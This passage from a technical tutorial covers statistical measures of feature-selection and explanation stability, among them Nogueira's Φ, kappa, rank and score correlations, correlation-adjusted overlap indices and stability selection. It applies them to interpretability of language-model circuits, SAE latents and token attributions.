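*How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, by Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, gives a version of this calculation that takes a few lines of Python. The code has to specify the sample variance, because NumPy divides by M rather than M − 1 by default. With that default, Φ for the four runs would be 0.64.

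Substituting the link between overlap and variance into the formula gives a second form:

Φ = (r̄ − k̄²/d) / (k̄ − k̄²/d)

This is Kuncheva's formula with averages in place of the overlap and size of a single pair. When all the sets have the same size, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. Φ is quicker to compute because it needs only the column frequencies, whereas averaging the index over 200 runs requires comparing 19,900 pairs.

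Φ is equal to Fleiss' kappa, a statistic published in 1971 that measures how far several raters, such as doctors making diagnoses, agree beyond chance. Here each run is a rater that labels each of the d items "selected" or "not selected". With two raters, kappa reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's π. For the two film-review lists, the runs give the same label to 16 of the 24 tokens, so the observed agreement is 0.667, and chance agreement is 0.625. Kappa is (0.667 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.11, the same as Kuncheva's index.

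Because Φ works for any set size, researchers can use it to tune the settings that determine the size. Nogueira and colleagues did this with synthetic data in which 50 of 100 features were relevant and strongly correlated. They ran the elastic net, a variant of the lasso that tends to keep correlated features together, on 100 bootstrap samples. With the penalty that gave the best fit, Φ was 0.34 and the models misclassified 14% of held-out examples. A heavier penalty raised Φ to 0.98 with the same error rate. The runs then always selected all the relevant features and rarely selected irrelevant ones.

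### Where set size still matters

As with Kuncheva's index, the correction for chance hardly changes the score of sparse explanations. When d is far larger than k̄, k̄²/d is close to zero and Φ approaches r̄/k̄, the average overlap divided by the average size. For two sets, this is the Dice index. If the runs select 1% of the universe on average, the correction lowers the score by at most about 0.01. With 20 latents from an SAE dictionary of 131,000, the correction is negligible. In the example above, enlarging the universe from ten edges to 1,000 raises Φ from 0.52 to 0.67, which matches the limit of 2/3 to two decimal places.

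Differences in set size still matter however large the universe is. The next table gives the highest possible scores for two sparse sets, which occur when the larger set contains the smaller. The last column gives Pearson's correlation between the two rows of the selection table.

| Larger size ÷ smaller size | Jaccard | Φ | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
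| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Φ is more lenient than Jaccard, but it still has a ceiling for sets of different sizes because only identical sets can reach the maximum. Whether this ceiling is a fault depends on what the size means. If a researcher claims that a behaviour needs exactly three edges, a run that returns 12 contradicts the claim. If the size is just a by-product of where a threshold fell, the two runs may differ only in the cut-off.

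We can calculate how much of a low score comes from size alone by replacing the overlap between each pair of runs with the size of the smaller set, which is the most the pair could share. In the four-run example, these sizes average 2.5, and substituting 2.5 for r̄ in the second form of Φ gives a ceiling of 0.76. The observed score of 0.52 is 0.48 below 1. The varying sizes account for 0.24 of that gap, and the choice of edges accounts for the other 0.24.

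Unequal sizes also upset the correction for chance. The proof by Nogueira and colleagues gives every run the same selection probability, k̄/d, but a run that selects kᵢ items has a probability of kᵢ/d. When sizes differ, the average Φ of blind selections is therefore slightly below zero:

average Φ under random selection = −v / [M k̄ (d − k̄)]

Here v is the sample variance of the set sizes. If two sets, one of 3 tokens and one of 12, are drawn at random from a 24-token sentence, the average Φ is −0.16. With five runs of each size it is −0.02, and it approaches zero as the universe grows. The bias therefore matters mostly when comparing two or three token lists. Replacing k̄²/d in the second form of Φ with the average of kᵢkⱼ/d over all pairs removes the bias.

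Pearson's correlation doesn't have this bias, because its numerator for two sets is r − k₁k₂/d. *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (Nogueira and Brown, 2016) found that it had all the properties the paper required at the time. However, it is undefined whenever a run selects nothing, as a circuit search with a strict threshold might. Φ is still defined if at least one other run selects something.

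### Confidence intervals and tests

Φ computed from a few runs estimates the value that infinitely many runs would give. In the three simulations that Nogueira and colleagues describe, with true values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate was generally within 0.05 of the true value after about ten runs and within 0.01 after about 100. They warn against treating these figures as a general rule.

For a confidence interval, they use a variance formula that Gwet derived for Fleiss' kappa in 2008. Each run i gets a value Φᵢ, which is higher when the run selects items that other runs also select. Write q for k̄/d, qᵢ for kᵢ/d, and aᵢ for the sum of the selection frequencies of the items in run i, divided by d. Then

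Φᵢ = [aᵢ − q·qᵢ + (Φ/2)(2q·qᵢ − q − qᵢ + 1)] / [q(1 − q)]

The estimated variance of Φ is 4/M² times the sum of squared differences between the Φᵢ and their mean. The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of Φ. For the four-run example, the interval is 0.35 to 0.70.

The formula assumes many runs. With 100 runs and 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 93.8 to 94.3% of simulations. With very few runs, the formula can fail completely. Two runs of equal size always have the same Φᵢ, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval for the film-review lists shrinks to the single point 0.11. The interval also shrinks to a point when all runs return the same set. Ten identical runs give an interval from 1 to 1, although at the 95% level they are compatible with about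 one run in four returning a different set.

Medical statisticians have criticised intervals for kappa more broadly, but part of that criticism concerns a different formula from the one Nogueira and colleagues use. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* found that the usual large-sample interval for Fleiss' kappa contained the true value far too rarely, while bootstrap intervals worked well. The large-sample interval failed because its standard error is valid only when the true kappa is zero. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also recommends the bootstrap.

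Bootstrapping the runs of a selection table, however, raises Φ by roughly (1 − Φ)/M, where M is the number of runs, because drawing with replacement produces duplicate runs that agree perfectly. With ten runs and a Φ of 0.5, the shift is about 0.05, so a bootstrap interval needs a correction.

To compare two procedures, Nogueira and colleagues divide the difference between their Φ values by the square root of the sum of their variances. A statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a simulation with true values of 0.80 and 0.75 and 1,000 runs of each procedure, the median absolute value of the statistic was 3.8. Since the statistic grows with the square root of the number of runs, 100 runs would typically give about 1.2, and the test would usually miss the difference. The test treats the two tables as independent. If both procedures ran on the same bootstrap samples, their results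 probably rise and fall together, and a paired comparison would be more sensitive.

More bootstrap runs cannot make up for a lack of data. Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results*, point out that the ideal test would use many datasets from the same population, and that researchers use bootstrap samples because they usually have only one dataset. A thousand bootstrap runs can give a very precise estimate of Φ for resamples of one set of prompts, but it can remain unclear how stable the explanation would be on new prompts.

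### What counts as a good score

Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from the literature on kappa that labels values below 0.40 poor, values from 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good, and values above 0.75 excellent. These cutoffs are conventions and don't follow from the derivation of Φ. For two sparse sets of equal size, the cutoffs correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.25 and 0.60. The nested sets of three and 12 edges cannot score above 0.40, even though both runs select every edge in the smaller set. The confidence interval for the four-run example extends from poor to nearly excellent.

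A method's label can also change with the data. Jiang and colleagues ran four selection methods on simulated microbiome datasets with six real signals each. In the settings with easier correlation patterns, the most stable method had an average stability of 0.76, but its scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.97 depending on the numbers of samples and features. Higher Φ went with fewer false positives, while prediction error had no clear relation to them. These results support using Φ to compare methods on the same data, but give little support for a fixed pass mark. A single score also doesn't show which items are stable, such as edge A, which appears in every run of the four-run example.

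### Objections to the measure

Φ is a form of kappa, so it has kappa's well-known paradox that raters can agree on nearly every case and still score low if one category is rare. This is reasonable for sparse explanations, because most of that agreement is on items that neither run selected, and the same agreement inflates the Hamming index.

The paradox is more awkward for large selections. Suppose two circuits each keep 95 of 100 edges and share 91. Their Jaccard index is 0.92, but Φ is only 0.16. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the selection table leaves Φ unchanged, so these circuits get the same score as two sets of five edges that share one. For a circuit that keeps most of the model, Φ in effect measures agreement about what to leave out. That is useful if the circuit is meant to show which parts are unnecessary, but it misleads readers who take it as agreement about the parts that remain.

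Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of stability should include strict monotonicity. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that this property defines what a measure should capture, and that other definitions are possible. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, leave it off their list of properties and treat "fully defined" as optional, because many studies fix the number of features in advance. Their measure turns each set into a probability distribution, spread evenly over the selected items, and compares the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For sets, it is the same as Guzmán's measure in the audit.

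The two definitions can rank the same results differently. Nogueira and colleagues give a counterexample with two collections of four runs. The runs return {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {3, 4} in the first collection, and {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} in the second. Φ is higher for the first collection (0.17 against 0.03), where any two runs share an item. The divergence measure is higher for the second (0.31 against 0.24), where the runs draw on fewer items. Either collection could reasonably count as more stable.

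The divergence measure has a more serious weakness when runs are few. Two disjoint sets have a divergence of log 2, which the measure divides by log(d/k) and subtracts from 1. If each set holds 1% of the universe, the score is 1 − log 2/log 100 = 0.85, even though the sets share nothing. The measure is corrected for chance only when the number of runs is very large, although both papers describe it as corrected for chance. It is therefore a poor choice for comparing two sparse explanations.

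Hamer and Dupont object in *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure* (2021) that Φ ignores how much each selected feature matters. In one of their examples, 30 models use 20 features each, and Φ is 0.72. But the 15 features that recur most often carry only about a quarter of the total importance, and a measure weighted by importance gives 0.21. In another example, every model uses the same 20 features, so Φ is 1, but their importance varies so much between models that the weighted measure gives 0.53.

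Hamer and Dupont also found that Φ rises when a stable group of correlated features gets larger, even if the group's total importance stays the same. The same could happen with SAE latents. Suppose each run selects two latents from a large dictionary, one that every run selects and one that no other run selects. Φ is then about 0.5. If a larger dictionary splits the recurring latent into four that always appear together, Φ rises to 0.8, although the explanation is no more reliable.

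## Rankings, scores and interchangeable items

Reducing attribution scores to a top-k list discards their order, size and sign, and can turn a tiny difference between runs into a large one.

Suppose two runs of an attribution method score the words of "the plot is thin but charming":

| Run | charming | thin | plot | but | the | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
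| 2 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

No score changes by more than 0.01 between the runs. If the analyst ranks the words by absolute score and keeps the top three, the third word is "plot" in run 1 and "but" in run 2, so the Jaccard index is 0.50. The index is 0 if the analyst keeps only the top word, and 1 for the top two or top four.

### Measures that keep the order or the scores

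Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of items and asks whether both runs put them in the same order. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. The six words form 15 pairs, of which three change order, so Kendall's correlation is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Spearman's correlation uses the difference between an item's two ranks. With n items and rank differences δ, it is

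ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here every word moves by one place, which gives 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and is 0.999.

Other measures cover only the top k items. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, define four of them. Feature agreement, which is the same measure as POG, is the share of the k items that both lists contain. Rank agreement counts only shared items in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. For the top three words, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 0.67, but rank agreement is 0 because "charming" and "thin" have swapped places. If run 2 had given "thin" a score of +0.41, sign agreement would fall to 0.33 and feature agreement would not change. Rank agreement is very strict because a single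 new item at the top of a list pushes all the others down a place, which can reduce the score to zero.

The divergence measure of Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell gives differences near the top of the list more weight than Kendall's and Spearman's correlations do. For a full ranking of n items, it assigns the item at rank r the probability

p(r) = (1 + 1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n) / (2n)

and then compares the runs' probability distributions. With six words, the probabilities fall from 0.29 for the first to 0.10 for the last. The two runs score 0.87, and the swap of "charming" and "thin" accounts for almost four fifths of the loss. As with sets, the zero point is right only for many runs: two random rankings of six words would score about 0.5 on average.

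The measure also works on a ranked top-k list. Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell simulated lists of the top 600 features out of 2,000, with about 350 in common. Kuncheva's index stayed the same regardless of where in the ranking the lists differed, while the ranked version of the measure was lower when they differed near the top. But order has little effect when the lists contain the same features. Lists of the same 600 features in random order still scored slightly above 0.90.

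A measure can also weight items by importance, as Hamer and Dupont's does. The weighted Jaccard index is a simple version. It takes the smaller and larger of each item's two absolute scores, then divides the sum of the smaller scores by the sum of the larger ones.

| Measure | Value for the two runs |
|---|---|
| Rank agreement, top three | 0 |
| Jaccard, top three | 0.50 |
| Kendall | 0.60 |
| Sign agreement, top three | 0.67 |
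| Spearman | 0.83 |
| Jensen–Shannon, full ranking | 0.87 |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.94 |
| Pearson | 0.999 |

### Pearson against Kendall

Around 2020, many researchers judged explanation methods for text classifiers by how strongly their token rankings correlated, usually measured with Kendall's tau. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found mostly weak correlations for DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. They also found that explanations could look similar despite a weak correlation. For one film-review sentence, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average Kendall correlation was 0.01.

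Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, blamed low agreement between explanation methods on the use of rank correlation to measure it. Most tokens in a sentence have scores near zero, so slight noise reshuffles their ranks. In their invented example, two methods explain why "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" is positive. Method A gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other six words 0.01 to 0.06, rising from left to right. Method B gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse order. Kendall's correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.43, while Pearson's is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues argue that Pearson's is the better measure because the relative sizes of the scores matter more than their exact order.

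They then compared four attribution methods on four datasets, using DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. Pearson's correlation was higher for every pair of methods, apart from one pair that agreed perfectly on both measures. For DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on the BiLSTM, for example, Kendall's correlation on long film reviews was 0.28 and Pearson's was 0.60. (DeepLIFT scores tokens by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input.)

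Pearson's correlation isn't necessarily a better measure than Kendall's just because its values are higher, since the two use different scales. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's correlation equals (2/π) arcsin r, where r is Pearson's, and is always closer to zero. A Pearson correlation of 0.45 then corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.30. In one of the comparisons by Jukić and colleagues, Pearson's was 0.45 and Kendall's was 0.31, so the difference in scale accounts for the whole gap. On the long film reviews, Pearson's was 0.60, which would correspond to a Kendall correlation of 0.41, but the observed value was 0.28, so there the two do seem to measure different things.

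A few large scores can also dominate Pearson's correlation. In the Rashomon example, the correlation across the six other words is −1. The correlation for the full sentence stays above 0.99 no matter how the small scores are shuffled among those words, because it reflects agreement about the one word with a large score. The same would happen if an attribution method always gave a large score to a formatting token, so recomputing the correlation without the largest scores is worthwhile.

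The choice of correlation measure can change a conclusion about whether attribution methods agree. Jukić and colleagues retrained the models with a penalty that pushes apart the internal vectors for the words of a sentence, hoping that the methods would then agree more. For the BiLSTM on long film reviews, average agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.52 by Kendall's measure but fell from 0.72 to 0.64 by Pearson's. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, agreement fell from 0.52 to 0.48 by Kendall's measure but rose from 0.66 to 0.70 by Pearson's. Neither measure is safe to use by default, though Neely and colleagues report that Pearson and Spearman gave results similar to Kendall's in their own experiments.

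This dispute dates from a period of small classifiers, so its figures may not apply to current language models. The statistical problem still arises whenever most scores are near zero.

### Agreement between methods is a different question

Those experiments compared different methods on the same model, whereas stability concerns repeated runs of one method. Agreement between methods is easy to confuse with stability because the same formulas measure both.

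Krishna and colleagues call conflict between explanation methods the disagreement problem. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into it. Of the 25, 24 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, but they still expected the methods to pick the same top features. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. On a news classifier, rank agreement on the top 11 words of each text was below 0.1 for most pairs.

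Some of these figures are hard to interpret without a chance baseline. The 11 words were a quarter of the average text, so random orderings would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02. On a dataset about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, and random lists have an average feature agreement of 0.71. A value of 0.7 on that dataset would therefore be no better than chance.

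On the datasets with tabular features, the methods formed two groups that agreed poorly with each other. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The simple model f = 3x₁ + x₂ shows why the groups differ. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both give scores of 3 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both give 3 and 10, so x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the first group measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature, and the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output relative to zero.

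Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such conflicts to five choices that define what a method computes:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input for comparison
- the path from the reference to the actual input
- the distribution of perturbed inputs
- the conservation rule, which governs how credit passes back through the network

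Changing only the value function can change the attribution scores. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ in the data. One version of SHAP replaces absent features with values drawn independently of the rest, and gives all the credit to x₁. Another infers absent features from those present, and splits the credit equally because knowing x₂ is enough to determine x₁. Each version could return the same scores on every run and still disagree with the other.

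Jukić and colleagues assume that a trained model has only one true importance ranking for a given decision, so that when methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey reply in effect that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed until someone has fixed the five choices. Their position is more convincing for methods that differ in these choices by design than for two methods that should approximate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues found average Kendall correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18 between two approximations of SHAP on DistilBERT. If both had the same target, at least one must have been a poor approximation.

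A stability experiment should therefore hold the five choices fixed. The runs then estimate the same quantity in the same units, so their scores are comparable. If someone puts LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients in one selection table as three "runs", a low Φ reflects both the differences between their definitions and noise.

### Interchangeable items

Rankings and scores do not help when two items carry the same information. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) gives an example from breast cancer data. One model uses the genes H3F3A and IL1RN, and another uses EIF5B and IAPP. The models share no genes, but the correlation is 0.974 between H3F3A and EIF5B and 0.994 between IL1RN and IAPP. The models make very similar predictions, yet every overlap index in the previous sections gives them its lowest score for sets of this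 size.

Correlated items also lower each other's scores. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) added noisy copies of the most important feature to a simulated dataset on household electricity. The original feature's share of the total credit from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, fell from 41% with one copy to 5% with eight. A feature can therefore drop out of the top k because others duplicate it. Correlated predictors also reduced stability in *TangledFeatures* (2025), which predicts torsional angles. When they were present, the top features by SHAP for one standard selector overlapped much less across bootstrap runs.

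Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, count near-duplicates as matches. The analyst picks a measure of similarity and a threshold θ, often an absolute correlation of 0.9. For two runs with r shared items, the adjusted score is

SMA = (r + a − E) / (√(k₁k₂) − E)

Here a is the number of extra matches between similar items, and E is the average of r + a for random sets of the same sizes. In the simplest version, SMA-Count, a is the smaller of two counts, both taken after removing the shared items. One is the number of items in run 1 that have a similar item in run 2, and the other is the number in run 2 that have a similar item in run 1.

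If the universe is just the four genes and the two runs select the two models above, then r = 0 and a = 2. E is the average of r + a over all 36 ways to choose a pair of genes for each run, which is 13/9, or about 1.44. The adjusted score is (2 − 1.44)/(2 − 1.44) = 1, while Kuncheva's index is −1. If run 2 instead selects H3F3A and its near-copy EIF5B, the runs share one gene, the number expected by chance, so Kuncheva's index is 0. The adjusted score is (1 − 1.44)/(2 − 1.44) = −0.8. It is lower because random sets have more ways to match under the adjusted rule, and both of run 2's genes carry nearly the same information.

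Bommert and Rahnenführer tested their measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven artificial features, which fell into three groups of similar features. Four ways of counting the extra matches gave almost the same scores. An older measure often gave higher scores to pairs already rated as stable, because it counted several items in one set as matching the same item in the other. That measure would give a perfect score to a set with one gene compared with a set of ten near-copies of that gene. SMA can give the same pair at most about 0.32, because it divides the single match by √(10 × 1), which is about 3.16.

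On four real datasets, the four versions again nearly coincided, and the unadjusted measure was closer to them because fewer features had near-duplicates. Computing E took up to 10,000 random draws for each score, and the versions that paired items one-to-one were too slow on large datasets. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore recommend SMA-Count, although it can overcount matches. If run 1 selects two copies of gene A and one of gene B, and run 2 selects another copy of A and two other copies of B, SMA-Count gives three matches, while one-to-one pairing gives two.

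The threshold also creates a cut-off problem of its own. In the four-gene example, raising θ from 0.9 to 0.98 excludes the pair with a correlation of 0.974, and the adjusted score falls from 1 to −0.29.

Zhang and colleagues avoid a threshold by comparing subspaces. The subspace of a set of features contains every prediction that a linear combination of them can make. If P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto the two subspaces, the similarity is

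τ = trace(P₁P₂)

For uncorrelated features, τ is the number of shared features. For two single features, it is their squared correlation. If the two gene pairs are unrelated, the two models have a similarity of 0.974² + 0.994² = 1.94 out of 2. The measure also detects equivalent sets that SMA misses. For example, two uncorrelated features of equal variance together contain the same information as their sum and difference, but each original feature has a correlation of only 0.71 with either of these. Gerasimov and colleagues ask a related question about SAE latents, which may be individually unstable even if the subspaces they span recur.

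### Group-level overlap, and how it can mislead

A simpler approach sorts similar items into groups and computes the Jaccard index on the groups. Sengupta and colleagues report this grouped index alongside the ordinary one, placing features with an absolute correlation of at least 0.85 in the same group. They compared four ways of scoring features for a fixed model. MCIR, their own method, measures how much information a feature adds about the model's output beyond that in closely related features. PCIR is an earlier score that does not condition on related features, and HSIC is a general measure of statistical dependence. For each method, they ranked the features on the full data and on random subsamples, then compared the top 30.

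| Method | Exact, 20% of data | Group, 20% | Exact, 60% of data | Group, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 0.585 | 0.641 | 0.627 | 0.655 |
| PCIR | 0.673 | 0.617 | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| SHAP | 0.644 | 0.574 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| HSIC | 0.674 | 0.609 | 0.787 | 0.742 |

With 20% of the data, MCIR is the least stable method by exact overlap and the most stable by group overlap. For the other three methods, the group index is lower than the exact one. Grouping adds credit when two runs select different members of the same group, but it can lower the index when both runs select several of the same members, because those matches count as one. For example, the lists {a₁, a₂, a₃, b} and {a₁, a₂, a₃, c} have an exact Jaccard index of 3/5, but as groups they are {a, b} and {a, c}, with an index of 1/3.

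But MCIR's lead may mean little. The paper's main text attributes these figures to a dataset of 561 phone-sensor features, while its appendix attributes them to a dataset of 41 features in 35 groups. If the appendix is right, two random lists of 30 features would have an exact Jaccard index of about 0.58 and a group index of about 0.6. MCIR's exact overlap with 20% of the data would then be no better than chance, and all four group scores would be close to chance. Neither index in the table corrects for chance overlap.

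The grouping threshold also affects the results. In a separate test with thresholds from 0.60 to 0.95, SHAP had the highest group index at every threshold, at 0.92 or above, although it comes last by group in the 20% comparison. From the loosest threshold to the strictest, MCIR's index fell from 0.64 to 0.55, while HSIC's rose from 0.43 to 0.51.

A loose enough rule can make unstable selections look stable. If every item belongs to one group, any two non-empty selections have a group-level Jaccard index of 1. SMA's correction for chance partly protects against this, because a looser rule also raises E, but it can't show that matched items play the same role in the model. For example, "excellent" and "terrible" occur in similar contexts, so a similarity rule based on context could match them even though they push a review's rating in opposite directions. Sengupta and colleagues warn that correlation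 within a group doesn't establish that its members are functionally or causally equivalent.

For language models, a stricter rule would treat two tokens, attention heads or latents as interchangeable only if replacing one with the other barely changes the model's output. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the stability scores, and should also report the overlap counting only identical items. Whether items are interchangeable also depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to edit one attention head needs to know whether the explanation keeps returning that head, not just a similar one.

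## Stability selection: keeping only the items that recur

Stability selection is itself a selection procedure. It computes how often each item is selected and keeps the items that recur most often. Φ and the overlap indices instead score the stability of a whole procedure.

### The algorithm and its error bound

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, wrap an existing selector in four steps:

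1. Draw a random half of the data, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half and record which items it picks.
3. Repeat about 100 times and compute each item's selection frequency.
4. Keep the items whose frequency is at least π, a threshold usually set between 0.6 and 0.9.

Sampling half the data without replacement behaves much like the bootstrap and takes less computation. If the selector has a tuning parameter, the original version of stability selection computes each item's selection frequency at a range of parameter values and uses the highest.

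The data to be halved depends on the explanation. For a circuit, it is the set of prompts, and for latents that predict a label, it is the labelled texts. LIME explains a single text, which can't be halved, but the set of masked copies it draws can be.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, with activity measurements for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. With the penalty that gave the best predictions on held-out samples, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also varied the penalty at random from gene to gene, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

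The method comes with a bound on V, the number of irrelevant ("noise") items that it keeps:

E(V) ≤ k̄² / [(2π − 1)d]

The term k̄²/d is the expected overlap of two random sets of k̄ items. It appears in the bound because the proof, in the form given by Shah and Samworth (2011) in *Variable selection with error control*, also compares two independent selections. If the data are split into two halves and the selector picks a noise item with probability p in each, it picks that item in both with probability p². If the item has a frequency of 0.9 over many such splits, it is missing from at most 10% of the half-samples. At most 20% of the splits can then contain a miss, so the share of splits in which the item appears in both halves is at least 0.8. This share has mean p², so by Markov's inequality it reaches 0.8 with probability at most p²/0.8. If p is at most k̄/d, summing this probability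 over all noise items gives the bound.

Two assumptions ensure that p is at most k̄/d. The noise items must be exchangeable, which means roughly that the selector treats them all alike. The selector must also be no worse than random guessing at telling real items from noise.

If each run selects 100 of an SAE's 16,384 latents, a threshold of 0.9 gives a bound of 10,000/(0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.8 false selections. If each run selects ten tokens from a 40-token text, the same threshold gives a bound of 100/(0.8 × 40), or about 3. The token frequencies add up to ten, so at most 11 tokens can reach a frequency of 0.9. If only four do, a bound of about three false selections is nearly useless.

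| Threshold π | 16,384 latents, k̄ = 100 | 16,384 latents, k̄ = 200 | 40 tokens, k̄ = 10 | 40 tokens, k̄ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Even a threshold of 1 lowers the bound for ten tokens only to 2.5. Selecting fewer tokens per run lowers it more, because k̄ is squared.

The bound is this weak partly because it allows for half-samples that reuse the same data. With LIME, each run can draw fresh masks, which makes the runs independent and avoids the problem. A token with a 25% chance of selection in each run would then have less than a one in a hundred million chance of appearing in at least 18 of 20 runs. This protects only against LIME's sampling noise, so a token whose LIME score is too high in every run would still pass.

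### Complementary pairs

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem applies when the analyst has run the selector on every possible half-sample, which takes 6,435 runs with only 15 data points. Shah and Samworth remove this requirement by running the selector on both halves of each split. Their bound holds for any number of these complementary pairs, even one, though they recommend 50.

They also drop both assumptions about the selector by changing what the bound controls. They call an item's selection probability low if it is at most some value θ, usually the average, k̄/d. The expected number of low-probability items kept is then at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number that a single run on half the data would pick. In their example, the selector picks 50 of 1,000 variables and π is 0.6. The factor is 0.05/0.2, so the procedure is expected to keep at most a quarter as many low-probability variables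 as a single run picks.

This guarantee limits how many items are kept by chance when the selector would seldom pick them on other data. It doesn't show that the items kept matter to the model. If the original assumptions hold, noise items have a low probability of being selected, and the original bound follows.

Shah and Samworth tighten the bounds by assuming that, for each low-probability item, the share of splits in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs and π = 0.9, this reduces the bound from 0.8 to about 0.3 for the 16,384 latents, and from 3.1 to about 1.1 for the 40-token text. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape tightens the bound further. In their simulations, the resulting procedure exceeded its target in only one case, where it selected an average of 1.034 low-probability variables against a target of 1. It lost some power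 when variables were highly correlated.

### Where the guarantee weakens

Exchangeability is doubtful for parts of a language model. For example, the earlier hypothetical procedure chooses from 234 components in Gemma 2 2B but always picks 23 of the 26 MLP blocks at random, whatever the task. Each block has a selection frequency of about 0.88, so nearly all 26 pass a threshold of 0.8. If none of them has a role specific to the task, that is about 26 false selections, while the original bound is below four. Shah and Samworth's guarantee still holds, but it doesn't limit these false selections because the MLP blocks are all high-probability items.

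Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, tested the original bound on false selections on thousands of simulated datasets. With the bound set to one, the plain lasso averaged 0.20 false selections. The group lasso, which selects predefined groups of variables together, averaged 1.27, and a variant with overlapping groups averaged 4.95. The variant averaged below 0.01 on three types of data but 12.95 on simulated human genomes. As the threshold fell, its false selections often jumped from none to 10 or 15, possibly because overlapping groups were selected together. A circuit search that requires edges to connect might behave similarly, since one false edge can bring in others along its path.

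Correlated items cause the opposite problem, because selections are divided among them. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved for a simple case that when two variables are equally good stand-ins for the same hidden cause, the lasso tends to pick one or the other with equal probability. With ten stand-ins, each would be selected in about a tenth of the runs, and none would pass any sensible threshold. In their simulation, ten variables each had a correlation of 0.9 with an important hidden cause, and ten others had weak effects of their own. Any one of the stand-ins would have been the best single predictor, but many of the weak variables were selected more often.

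Their remedy is to count the runs that select at least one member of a group of correlated variables. The analyst must then apply the error bound to groups, with k̄ as the average number of groups selected and d as the total number of groups. Large groups can often be selected by chance. If each run picks a random 10% of all items, it has a 65% chance of picking at least one member of a group of ten, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.6. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) instead transforms the variables to remove their correlations before selection.

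Researchers disagree about how much the settings matter. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results change little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. Shah and Samworth found that k̄ made surprisingly little difference when they adjusted the threshold to keep the same error level. In *Integrated path stability selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) cite several later studies that found the method sensitive to its settings, and they also found some dependence on the threshold in their own simulations. One way to choose k̄ is to tune the selector with Nogueira's measure. Nouraie and Muller (2024) do this in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* by taking the smallest lasso penalty at which Φ reaches 0.75.

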